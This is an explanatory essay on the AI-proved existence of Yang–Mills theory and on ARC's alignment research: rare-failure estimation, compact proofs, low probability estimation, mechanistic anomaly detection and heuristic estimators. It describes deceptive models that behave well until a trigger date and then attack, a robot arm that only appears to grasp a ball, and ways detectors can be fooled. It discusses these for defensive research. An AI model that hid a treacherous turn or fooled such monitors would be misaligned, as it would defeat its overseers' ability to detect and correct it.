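Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed their theory in 1954, and versions of it now describe electromagnetism and both nuclear forces. In *Yang–Mills for mathematicians*, Chatterjee finds it remarkable that physicists make such accurate predictions with quantum field theories "without really understanding what these objects are".

One way to make predictions is to replace space and time with a grid of points. On a finite grid the theory is an enormous but well-defined integral, which computers estimate by sampling. Physicists repeat the calculation on finer grids and extrapolate to zero spacing. To show that the theory exists, mathematicians have to prove that this process has a suitable limit in infinite volume.

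In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that a four-dimensional theory simpler than Yang–Mills, and closely related to the Ising model, loses all its interactions in the continuum limit. Physicists had expected this from renormalization arguments. They expect Yang–Mills theory to keep its interactions because the strong force weakens at short distances.

OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that an unreleased model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains the force carriers but no matter. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The written version is 1,147 pages long, and the formal version is about a million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As recently as March, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) had presented, as a proof of concept, a Lean proof for a much easier theory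 in which particles don't interact.

Five physicists reviewed OpenAI's formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists and accepted it on November 10. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, so the committee had to decide whether it proves the announced theorem. That required physicists' judgment, because no computer check can show that a definition captures what people mean by Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but it also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution raised a similar issue about whether a formal version matches what it is meant to represent.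 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team found differences between the solution's Lean version and the accompanying paper.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that the theorem answers the existence half of the Millennium Prize problem, though he doesn't challenge the proof itself. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official statement excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes further properties of the limit. A weak-existence argument shows that the approximations stay within bounds, so some selection of them must converge. Different selections can converge to different limits, as they do for the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, …. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official statement with Witten, was on the committee that accepted the result.

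The proof shows physicists that a consistent Yang–Mills theory remains when the grid spacing goes to zero, but it doesn't change their predictions. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Witten calls it a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) suggests that rigorous foundations could help in controversial cases, where sceptics don't trust the usual approximations. So far the proof has added little understanding of the kind Thurston wanted. When the committee accepted the result, its members said they did not claim to fully understand the written version. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

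The other half of the prize problem, the mass gap, was still open in late November. It requires a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Simulations have long put that mass near 1.7 GeV, almost twice the proton's. Douglas (2004), in *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*, wrote that a full solution would demonstrate a key feature of the strong force. Witten thinks a proof could also help explain why quarks bind together into protons and neutrons. He guesses that such a proof is "pretty far off", because nobody has done groundwork for the mass gap comparable to Balaban's, though he admits that this guess may turn out to look foolish.

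## Why alignment researchers want a formal version

A model can pass every test and still fail disastrously on an input too rare to appear in any of them. A billion test runs will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten billion runs. If people send the model a billion requests a day, the failure will happen about every ten days, and more often if someone is trying to cause it.

Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center describes a simple plan for training such failures away. Developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that make the model produce outputs the detector flags, and train the model to behave differently on those inputs. But a model smarter than the detector may fool it, and even with a perfect detector, developers can't quickly measure a very small failure rate by sampling.

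### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Neyman illustrates the measurement problem with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. Each condition has a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce this event once. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million runs, or 3 million in total, and multiply the results. A million runs produce only about one hit per condition, so the estimate is rough but gives a fair idea of the order of magnitude.

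The answer changes enormously if the conditions are correlated. Suppose all three depend on a trigger that is present in one input in 10,000. With the trigger, each condition holds independently one time in 100, and without it none of them ever holds. Each condition still has a probability of 10⁻⁶, but the probability of a catastrophe is now

10⁻⁴ × (10⁻²)³ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is a hundred million times the first estimate, although the correlation coefficient between any two conditions is only about 0.01. The 3 million runs would probably not reveal the problem, because any given two conditions both hold on only one input in 100 million. The probability would be 10⁻⁶ if all three conditions were the same, and zero if they excluded each other.

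The calculation is easy again once an explanation includes the trigger. In a million runs, about 100 inputs contain the trigger, and each of the three conditions holds on about one of those 100. Multiplying the probability of the trigger (10⁻⁴) by the three conditional probabilities (10⁻² each) gives roughly 10⁻¹⁰.

People who test AI agents already face this problem when they estimate how often an agent completes a task it rarely manages. One method is to split the task into milestones and combine their success rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that this makes the estimate less noisy than plain sampling but also biases it.

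### What a proof costs

An overlooked correlation can't make a proven conclusion false. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated what this certainty requires. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so they could run each model on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

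Gross and colleagues then looked for shorter proofs based on how the models work. Each model has a single attention layer, which sets how much each input number affects the output. The layer gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, and the model then copies the number with the most attention. Most of their 102 proof strategies use this explanation. Each strategy uses the model's weights to calculate a minimum accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach.

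| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify two matrices, with crude error bounds | 4 million | 0.0003% |

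The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantees weaken quickly as proofs use even less computation. The attention pattern comes from a product of four matrices, and the simple approximation of this product has only a small error. But if a proof approximates the matrices separately and assumes that their errors combine in the worst possible way, its error bound is orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee becomes useless.

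This gets worse as networks grow. If a proof can show only that each layer at most doubles an error, it has to allow for a billionfold increase over 30 layers, even if the real error never grows. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up. They suggest replacing the worst case with a heuristic estimate of the typical case. ARC, which funded their work, hopes to provide such estimates.

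Later work improved the explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained on generalizations of clock addition. Its more detailed explanation gives a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. For clock addition itself, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains a nonlinear layer as a way of approximating an integral. An earlier analysis had listed that layer's behaviour on every input, which doesn't compress anything and is impossible for larger problems.

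In all these cases, someone had to devise a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gives a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer, but the errors for the whole model are too large to guarantee anything.

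### Do AI provers remove the need?

The proof that Yang–Mills theory exists suggests that the work of writing proofs may soon no longer be the main obstacle. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to define, run and verify neural networks inside Lean, so that a theorem applies to the network people use. AI provers will probably prove many guarantees that no human would have had time to prove.

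However, even a perfect prover can't find a short proof if none exists. Consider a random puzzle with 1,000 yes-or-no variables and 10,000 rules. Each rule picks three variables and forbids one of their eight possible combinations. A particular assignment satisfies any one rule with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is

2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁷⁹

A random puzzle of this kind therefore almost certainly has no solution. Proving that a particular puzzle has none is much harder. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that, for nearly all such puzzles, the shortest proof by resolution grows exponentially with the number of variables. Resolution is the form of reasoning behind most standard solvers. Other proof systems might do better, but most complexity theorists believe that every system needs extremely long proofs for some statements of this type.

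The one-line estimate can still be wrong, for example if someone built the puzzle around a hidden solution.

A trained network may contain a lot of noise that cancels simply because noise usually does. Proving that it cancels in a particular network might require checking an astronomical number of cases. Nobody has shown that the safety properties people care about require such long proofs, and some may have short ones. But ARC's main reason for wanting heuristic arguments has always been the length of proofs, which better provers don't change.

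### What human-readable explanations leave out

Most interpretability researchers look for explanations that people can understand. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is a good description of the models that Gross and colleagues trained, but we can't work out from it how accurate the models are or when the parts it leaves out will matter.

Researchers often test an explanation by removing whatever it leaves out and checking whether the model still works. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of a model's attention that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. In a large language model, researchers can run this test only on a sample of inputs, so a component that matters on one input in a billion would look useless.

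*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a formal test of an explanation, because an accurate explanation gives a tight guarantee and a simple one gives a short proof. Researchers can use this test to compare explanations precisely, but only where they can prove something meaningful.

ARC instead drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. Neyman expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. It would be written in a formal language, and an algorithm would use it to calculate an estimate. The explanation could then capture structure too complicated for anyone to follow, but nobody could catch a mistake by reading it, so people would have to trust the algorithm.

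### Low probability estimation

Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, explains the first use of such an algorithm with an example of deceptive alignment. In the example, from *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a model works out the current year from whatever it reads and behaves well until 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice that other details, such as the name of the president, don't fit the date.

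In low probability estimation, testers randomize the president's name and any other details they are unsure of, so that at least a few of the possible inputs would convince the model. They don't have to produce a convincing fake themselves. They also formally define what counts as a catastrophe. An algorithm then estimates the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal structure, and developers select or train models to lower this estimate. Hilton imagines an algorithm that finds three neurons, each of which checks one detail, and works out that the model would misbehave if all three fired together. It could do this without knowing any input that makes them fire.

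Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested a much simpler version. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight types of random text, including Python code, Spanish and strings of hexadecimal digits. A "catastrophe" meant that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was a particular target token. They chose up to 256 targets for each type of text, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few to see most of these events even once.

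Two of the methods used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. For example, 30 fair coins all land heads about once in a billion tries. If we bias each coin to land heads 90% of the time, this happens in 4.2% of tries. We then count each success as (0.5/0.9)³⁰, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, and the average comes out right:

0.042 × 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻³⁰

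Wu and Hilton's gradient method made individual tokens more common if they tended to raise the target's score. Their random-walk method changed one token at a time and favoured whole texts with a high score, so it could account for combinations of tokens.

A third method applied the presumption of independence. It split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a single important direction and the other containing the rest. It then combined the first part from every run with the second part from every other run, turning 65,000 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The fourth method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

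The table shows the average losses, where lower is better. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Presumption of independence | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
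| Importance sampling, gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling scored better than the method based on independence at every size. The latter improved when Wu and Hilton gave it many more runs, but it levelled off at a worse score. The two parts were uncorrelated but not independent, and more data could not fix that. This was a negative result for ARC's approach, although the method used only the last layer and very little of the model's structure.

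Wu and Hilton still see a reason to look for alternatives to importance sampling. The method has to find inputs that cause the rare event, so training against its estimates amounts to ordinary adversarial training. If a model computes the cryptographic hash SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling fails. Treating the output as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output.

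Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and tokens as Wu and Hilton. They point out that both importance-sampling methods often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If a target token usually scores far below the top-scoring token, the method first estimates how often the gap is moderately small, then how often it is smaller still among those cases, and so on. Nine stages with a probability of 1/10 each multiply to 10⁻⁹. The method samples artificial activations from a fitted distribution, so it doesn't have to find real text that produces them.

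When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the independence method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the independence method's tendency to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, let it outperform the new method. That bias could be useful in a safety audit, but it is a matter of luck and doesn't show that the independence assumption is sound. The new method also assumes independence within its fitted distribution. The true values are uncertain too, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

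*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use by estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked the same question repeatedly. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change. According to Parulekar and Liu, this needs far fewer samples than plain sampling. But it is again importance sampling, so it still depends on producing examples of the harm.

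### Would a tiny estimate mean anything?

One objection to low probability estimation is that the errors in the explanation would be larger than the probability being estimated. No explanation of a large network will be perfect, and if its errors add up to 0.001, an estimate of 10⁻¹² is meaningless. Training the model to reduce that estimate may only change the errors. Small errors also matter more for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens when a normally distributed quantity is more than seven standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹². If the true standard deviation is just 10% larger than estimated, the catastrophe is nearly 80 times as likely.

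How serious this is depends on the structure. In Neyman's example, overestimating each of the three probabilities by 10% raises the result by only a third, because the errors multiply a tiny number rather than add to it. Hilton also cares less about the exact figure than about finding the dangerous mechanism. If the algorithm identifies the three neurons that check for 2032, training can remove the mechanism even if the estimated probability is wrong by a factor of 100. But this works only if the mechanism can be distinguished from everything the explanation fails to cover, and nobody has demonstrated that in a large model.

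A model's weights could also obscure the mechanism. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC proposes recording structure as it forms during training, before anything can obscure it.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Low probability estimation assumes that we can recognize a catastrophe from a model's output, but sometimes we can't. Neyman's *Heuristic Arguments* (2023) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. Christiano's standard example, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. The cameras may show a diamond in its vault because the diamond is there or because someone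 has tampered with the cameras.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch outputs that look good for a different reason than usual. Researchers first collect examples on which they trust the model. They then look for a formal explanation of why it does well on these examples, in terms of features of its activations. When the model later produces another good-looking output, they use the same features to predict how good it should look. If the features don't explain why the output looks as good as it does, they flag it.

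Neyman gives two reasons why flagging any unusual activations, though simpler, isn't enough. This method treats every direction in the activations as equally important, and it can miss unusual combinations. As with the two coins and their product, the relationship between three activations can change while each activation and each pair still looks normal.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC applied the idea to a model that behaves well until day 50 and then attacks. During training, the date is always earlier than day 50. Any explanation of the model's good behaviour therefore has to rely on its date check always giving the same answer. On day 50 the answer changes, the explanation no longer applies, and the detector raises an alarm before anyone knows what the model will do.

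The obvious problem is false alarms. A harmless model that has only seen dates before 2024 would set off the same alarm on January 1, 2024. Xu replies by separating new situations from those that resemble the training data. He argues that with a million trusted examples of the same kind, anything the detector has never seen should turn up only about once in a million inputs, and less often with more examples.

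That is reasonable for one internal check but less so for a whole network. Suppose a model contains 10,000 independent checks, each of which changes its answer once in a million inputs. After a million examples, about 3,700 of them will never have changed. Together, those 3,700 would cause a false alarm on about one input in 270, which could be far too many for a widely used model.

Xu hopes that the detector can recognize familiar reasoning in new situations. A model that has learned to add should use the same method on numbers larger than any it has seen, and an AI journalist can report an unexpected coup in the same way as any other event. Filan objected that whether reasoning counts as familiar depends on how broadly we describe it. If the description is broad enough, learning a new board game is the same as learning an old one, but waiting for a chance to take over and then taking it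 is also a single consistent strategy. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

Sometimes the two reasons may be almost impossible to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of Fermat's test for whether a number *n* is prime, which picks a random integer *a* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Mathematicians have tests that catch these exceptions, but they designed them for this problem, and ARC needs a method that would work without such special knowledge.

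The research group EleutherAI has tested simpler detectors on language models. Its *MAD research update* describes training models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". The detectors had to tell when a model was using Bob's rule. *MAD research update 2* reports that, outside arithmetic, the detectors did much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B, even though both models were trained the same way. Llama's average activations for Alice and Bob were closer together. EleutherAI called the results discouraging. They show that success on one model may not carry over to another, but they don't rule out ARC's method, which needs formal explanations that nobody can yet produce for models of this size.

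The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has largely set this use aside. Michael Winer of ARC said in 2026 that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence for one. He can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

Hilton has said that false alarms and lost estimates are among the objections that trouble him most, and that Christiano still expected to overcome them. But Hilton's own case for the research doesn't depend on either use. He thinks a formal theory of heuristic arguments that worked convincingly on neural networks would be valuable for much the same reasons as fully understanding those networks. He has accepted, however, that any realistic application must also deal with patterns that a model learns from data and that have no mathematical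 explanation. A researcher who has returned to ARC writes in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC's answers to such questions are much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, and easier to prove wrong.

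## The heuristic estimator: a proposed formal definition

Low probability estimation and mechanistic anomaly detection both need an algorithm that turns a formal explanation into a number. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues described what such an algorithm should do and called it a heuristic estimator. They knew of no algorithm that met all their requirements, and ARC still had none in 2024.

### From checking proofs to making estimates

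A proof checker takes a formal statement and a purported proof, and answers "proved", "disproved" or "undecided". A heuristic estimator takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments, and it always outputs a number:

G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ)

If Y equals 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, this number is a probability. The estimator has to accept several arguments at once because one heuristic argument rarely settles a question. If Alice finds a reason to think a statement is true and Bob finds a reason to think it is false, the estimate should reflect both. The estimator doesn't search for arguments, so the quality of its output depends on the arguments it receives.

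The definition doesn't specify what form an argument takes, so anyone who proposes an estimator also has to specify a formal language for its arguments. An argument could be a proof that Y lies between two bounds, the calculation of one term in a sum, or a list of quantities whose correlations matter.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a root, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The first argument proves that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The second proves that the digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

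To estimate a product, the heuristic estimator starts by presuming that the quantities being multiplied are independent. Suppose a logic circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of two internal gates is on, and each gate is on for 3/8 of all inputs. If the gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 for 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 0.47, of all inputs. In an example from the 2022 paper, the gates share an input and usually agree, so the true value is only 0.25. An argument that accounts for the shared input should lower the estimate.

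### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. As before, we presume that x and x + 2 are each prime with probability about 1/ln x, independently of each other. Adding up 1/(ln x)² for every x below one million gives about 6,250 pairs, but the true count is 8,169.

The estimate is too low because x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. Two independent numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so we should double the estimate. Multiples of 3 have the opposite effect. Two independent numbers both avoid them with probability 4/9, while x and x + 2 do so only when x leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For any odd prime p, the same reasoning gives a factor of

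p(p − 2)/(p − 1)²

| Small primes taken into account | Combined factor | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,247 | −24% |
| 2 | 2 | 12,494 | +53% |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 9,370 | +15% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1.406 | 8,785 | +8% |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 1.367 | 8,541 | +5% |
| All | 1.320 | 8,248 | +1% |

Each correction consists of a short proof about remainders, followed by a new presumption that everything else is independent. According to the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, further corrections become negligible as the range grows.

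Other heuristic estimates have needed much larger revisions. Christiano and colleagues apply the same method to the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, which has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2 (Fermat's last theorem). For n = 4, the first estimate is a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%. Three further arguments, about multiples of solutions, the spacing of fourth powers and remainders after division by 5, change it to 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%.

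For n = 3, however, the method predicts infinitely many solutions, including about three with a and b below a million. There are actually none. A large solution could only come from a smaller one through a particular formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are no solutions. Someone who noticed this would have to change the estimated probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

The method did better on an equation that Leonhard Euler studied, a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has no solutions, while the heuristic predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. In 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong. The smallest solution is

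95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

### Heat in a room

Christiano and colleagues also want to capture physical estimates, such as how quickly the temperature of a simulated room changes when someone opens a window. If we treat the velocities of different air molecules as uncorrelated, as Boltzmann did, we can estimate how fast heat flows.

They work through a smaller version with 15 billiard balls on a frictionless table. All the balls start in the left half and move at one metre per second in random directions. Each ball has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, so describing the whole table takes 60 numbers. If the balls are independent, we only need to track one distribution over four numbers, and the calculation takes no longer for 10²⁰ molecules than for 15 balls. After 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be in either half, so the chance that most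 of them are on the left is very close to 50%.

This estimate misses a correlation too. If every ball starts moving almost exactly parallel to the centre line, each in its own lane, the balls never collide and never leave the left half. The chance of such a start is tiny, but it shrinks only like 1/t¹⁵ with time t, while the bias in the independent estimate shrinks exponentially. After a long enough time, these rare starts account for most of the remaining bias towards the left. A proof would have to deal with every such possibility. For a large, complicated system, it might even have to rule out the evolution of living things that move the particles around.

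### Six requirements

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. Here Π stands for any set of arguments.

The first concerns constants. If Y is simply a number c that someone has written down, no argument should change its estimate:

G(c | Π) = c

This applies only to a number written out in full. The estimate of 2 × 2 can be wrong until the estimator receives an argument that includes the calculation.

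The second is linearity, which ordinary averages also obey:

G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π)

Without it, the estimated number of twin primes below a million could differ from the sum of the estimates for the two halves of the range.

The third is respect for proofs. If someone can prove that Y is at least zero, they should be able to turn the proof into an argument π* that guarantees

G(Y | π*, Π) ≥ 0

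whatever else is in Π. This makes the estimator at least as powerful as a proof checker. Together with linearity, it also ensures that two quantities can get the same estimate once someone proves them equal.

Fourth, an argument π* that is irrelevant to Y should make no difference, because otherwise anyone could shift an estimate with padding:

G(Y | π*, Π) = G(Y | Π)

Fifth, the order of the arguments shouldn't matter, and neither should repetition, since hearing a reason twice adds no evidence:

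G(Y | π₁, π₂) = G(Y | π₂, π₁, π₁)

The last is the presumption of independence. If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then

G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) G(Y | Π)

The fourth and sixth properties are still informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

Simple estimators fail these tests. One candidate takes proofs of upper and lower bounds and outputs the midpoint. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint for AB is 1/2, although independence gives 1/4. The other three combinations, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), also get 1/2. The four estimates sum to 2, but the four quantities always sum to 1, so the midpoint rule violates linearity.

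Another candidate multiplies probabilities at every step of a logic circuit. It gives "x and not x" a probability of 1/4, though that statement is never true. It takes no arguments as input, so even a proof can't correct its estimate.

A better candidate lets arguments list which covariances to track and sets all the others to zero. The 2022 paper extends this idea to higher cumulants in an algorithm called cumulant propagation. But suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and no argument mentions X and Z. Then the estimate for the average of a square is

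E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

This violates respect for proofs, since a square is never negative. Turbulence researchers ran into a similar problem when their closure produced negative energies. We could replace every negative estimate of a square with zero, but that would discard information and could break linearity.

For logic circuits, one estimator achieves both linearity and respect for proofs. It is based on linear programming, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints. But its estimates can change when someone adds an uninformative argument, which violates the fourth requirement.

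### True arguments that mislead

A true argument can make an estimate worse. In the twin-prime table, accounting for the prime 2 is correct and necessary, but on its own it more than doubles the error. Christiano and colleagues don't think any estimator could improve with every argument, so they don't require it.

Someone can deliberately skew the estimate by choosing which arguments to present, even if every argument is valid. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher. Proving only those nine raises the estimate from 90 to 109.5, while proving only the other eleven lowers it to 58.5. The true answer is 78.

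For some infinite sums, this kind of selection can shift the estimate by any amount. Suppose the terms are 1, 1/2^(2/3), 1/3^(2/3) and so on, each with a random sign. The full sum almost certainly converges, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. However many terms the estimator has already considered, someone can still push the estimate as high as they like by revealing more positive ones.

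Letting two opponents take turns doesn't solve this. Suppose a third of the terms are positive and twice as large as the negative terms near them. The positive and negative terms balance overall, but the person arguing for a high total moves the estimate more per argument than their opponent does, so the estimate rises without limit.

A person hearing these arguments would ask who had selected them and why, but a heuristic estimator receives only the arguments. The 2024 paper suggests surprise accounting, which penalizes an argument for each computation it presents and so favours short explanations over long lists of selected cases. This could help people find good arguments, but it wouldn't stop a bad set of arguments from misleading the estimator.

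Christiano and colleagues hope that these problems affect only badly behaved quantities. For a convincing informal argument that Y is about μ, they want a formal version π such that

G(Y | π, Π) ≈ μ for every Π

In the twin-prime example, π would include all the known corrections, and nothing in Π should move the estimate far from 8,250. The main difficulty is doing this without also accepting bad arguments for false conclusions. Christiano and colleagues have no general definition of a bad argument. They propose to test estimators on cases where a large revision would astonish experts, and to keep some cases secret so that nobody can build the answers into an estimator.

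Such cases seem common in number theory. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the subject and thought they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard.

### Unpredictable errors

The six requirements still allow many unreasonable estimators, so the 2024 paper looks for another condition. If we expect an estimate to be too low, we should already have raised it. An estimator that follows this principle should always expect its own error to be zero:

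G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

A more general version, called iterated estimation, concerns arguments that the estimator hasn't received yet. If Π contains everything in Π′ and possibly more, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

For example, after the argument about √101, the estimator puts the digit sum at 90.5. At that point, its prediction of its own estimate after the argument about √102 should also be 90.5. Under a further condition, error orthogonality, the estimator's estimates of other quantities can't predict its error either.

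These conditions are hard to use because they involve questions about the estimator itself. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by writing code that detects such questions and returns the required answer, without improving any other estimate. The conditions are also little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest question they cover contains the estimator's own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer G with an average over a distribution D of similar problems. They call the resulting condition accuracy:

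E_D[(Y − G(Y | Π)) X] = 0

X is a quantity we can easily calculate for each problem. If X is always 1, the condition requires the errors to average zero. For any other X, it means adding a multiple of X to the estimate wouldn't reduce the average squared error.

Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent Gaussian random variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁. With X = c₁, the left-hand side is the average of 2c₁², which is 2, so the estimate fails the test. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate would make it equal Y exactly.

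Accuracy suggests a way to combine arguments. We can treat the estimate from each argument as a predictor and use linear regression to find the best weights. The combined estimate is then accurate with respect to every predictor. Christiano and colleagues tried this on two problems and found serious difficulties with the method in both.

### Products and permanents

The first problem is to estimate the average product of n jointly Gaussian quantities with mean zero. For four quantities, this average is given by the three-term formula from the theory of turbulence, with one product of covariances for each way to pair the quantities. For 20 quantities there are 654,729,075 pairings, so we can't add up all the products for large n.

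An argument can still calculate part of this sum. For example, if we divide 20 quantities into five groups of four and allow pairings only within groups, we cover 3⁵ = 243 pairings by multiplying five short sums. Another argument might use different groups and cover a different set of pairings.

To combine two such arguments by regression, we need to know how many pairings they share. If they share none, we add their partial sums. If they cover equally many pairings and share half of them, we weight each partial sum by 2/3. But for the kinds of partial sum in the 2024 paper, counting the shared pairings can be as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic puzzle.

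We can often estimate the overlap by drawing random pairings from one argument and checking whether the other includes them. This fails when the arguments are almost identical, because the number of draws needed can grow exponentially with n. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no fast method can combine all such arguments accurately, but they leave open whether one could do it approximately.

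The second problem is to estimate the permanent of a matrix. To calculate a permanent, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. For example, suppose the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

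Suppose Ann can do all three jobs, Ben can do the first two, and Cal can do only the first. There is one complete assignment: Cal gets the first job, Ben the second and Ann the third. Three heuristic arguments each start from the 6 ways to match three workers with three jobs:

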